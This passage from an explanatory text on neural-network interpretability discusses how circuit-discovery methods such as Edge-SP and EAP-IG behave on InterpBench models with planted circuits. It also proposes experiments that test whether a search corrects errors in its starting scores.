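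Geng and colleagues found more variation with mask learning. On each of ten InterpBench models, Edge-SP returned 30 different circuits from 30 seeds. The circuits' average agreement with the network's answers ranged from 94 to 100 per cent across the models. The seeds also changed the prompts, so these results don't isolate the effect of the starting point. Geng and colleagues counted every outgoing connection of a planted circuit's components as part of that circuit. Some of these connections may do nothing, and the circuits Edge-SP returned may differ mainly in which of them they contain.

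No published benchmark appears to have compared score-based and random starts on planted circuits. Such a test would show directly whether training corrects errors in the starting scores. For example, EAP-IG might miss four planted edges and wrongly rank two idle edges highly. If a search started from those scores recovers three of the four planted edges and drops both idle ones, it has corrected five of the six errors. If it repeats all six errors while searches from random starts avoid them, the errors came from the scores.

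The researcher could also start the search with a deliberate error, giving an idle edge the highest starting value and a planted edge the lowest, then count how often training reverses their order. A search that fails to correct this error in a small network with a known circuit is unlikely to be reliable in a larger one, where nobody can check the answer.
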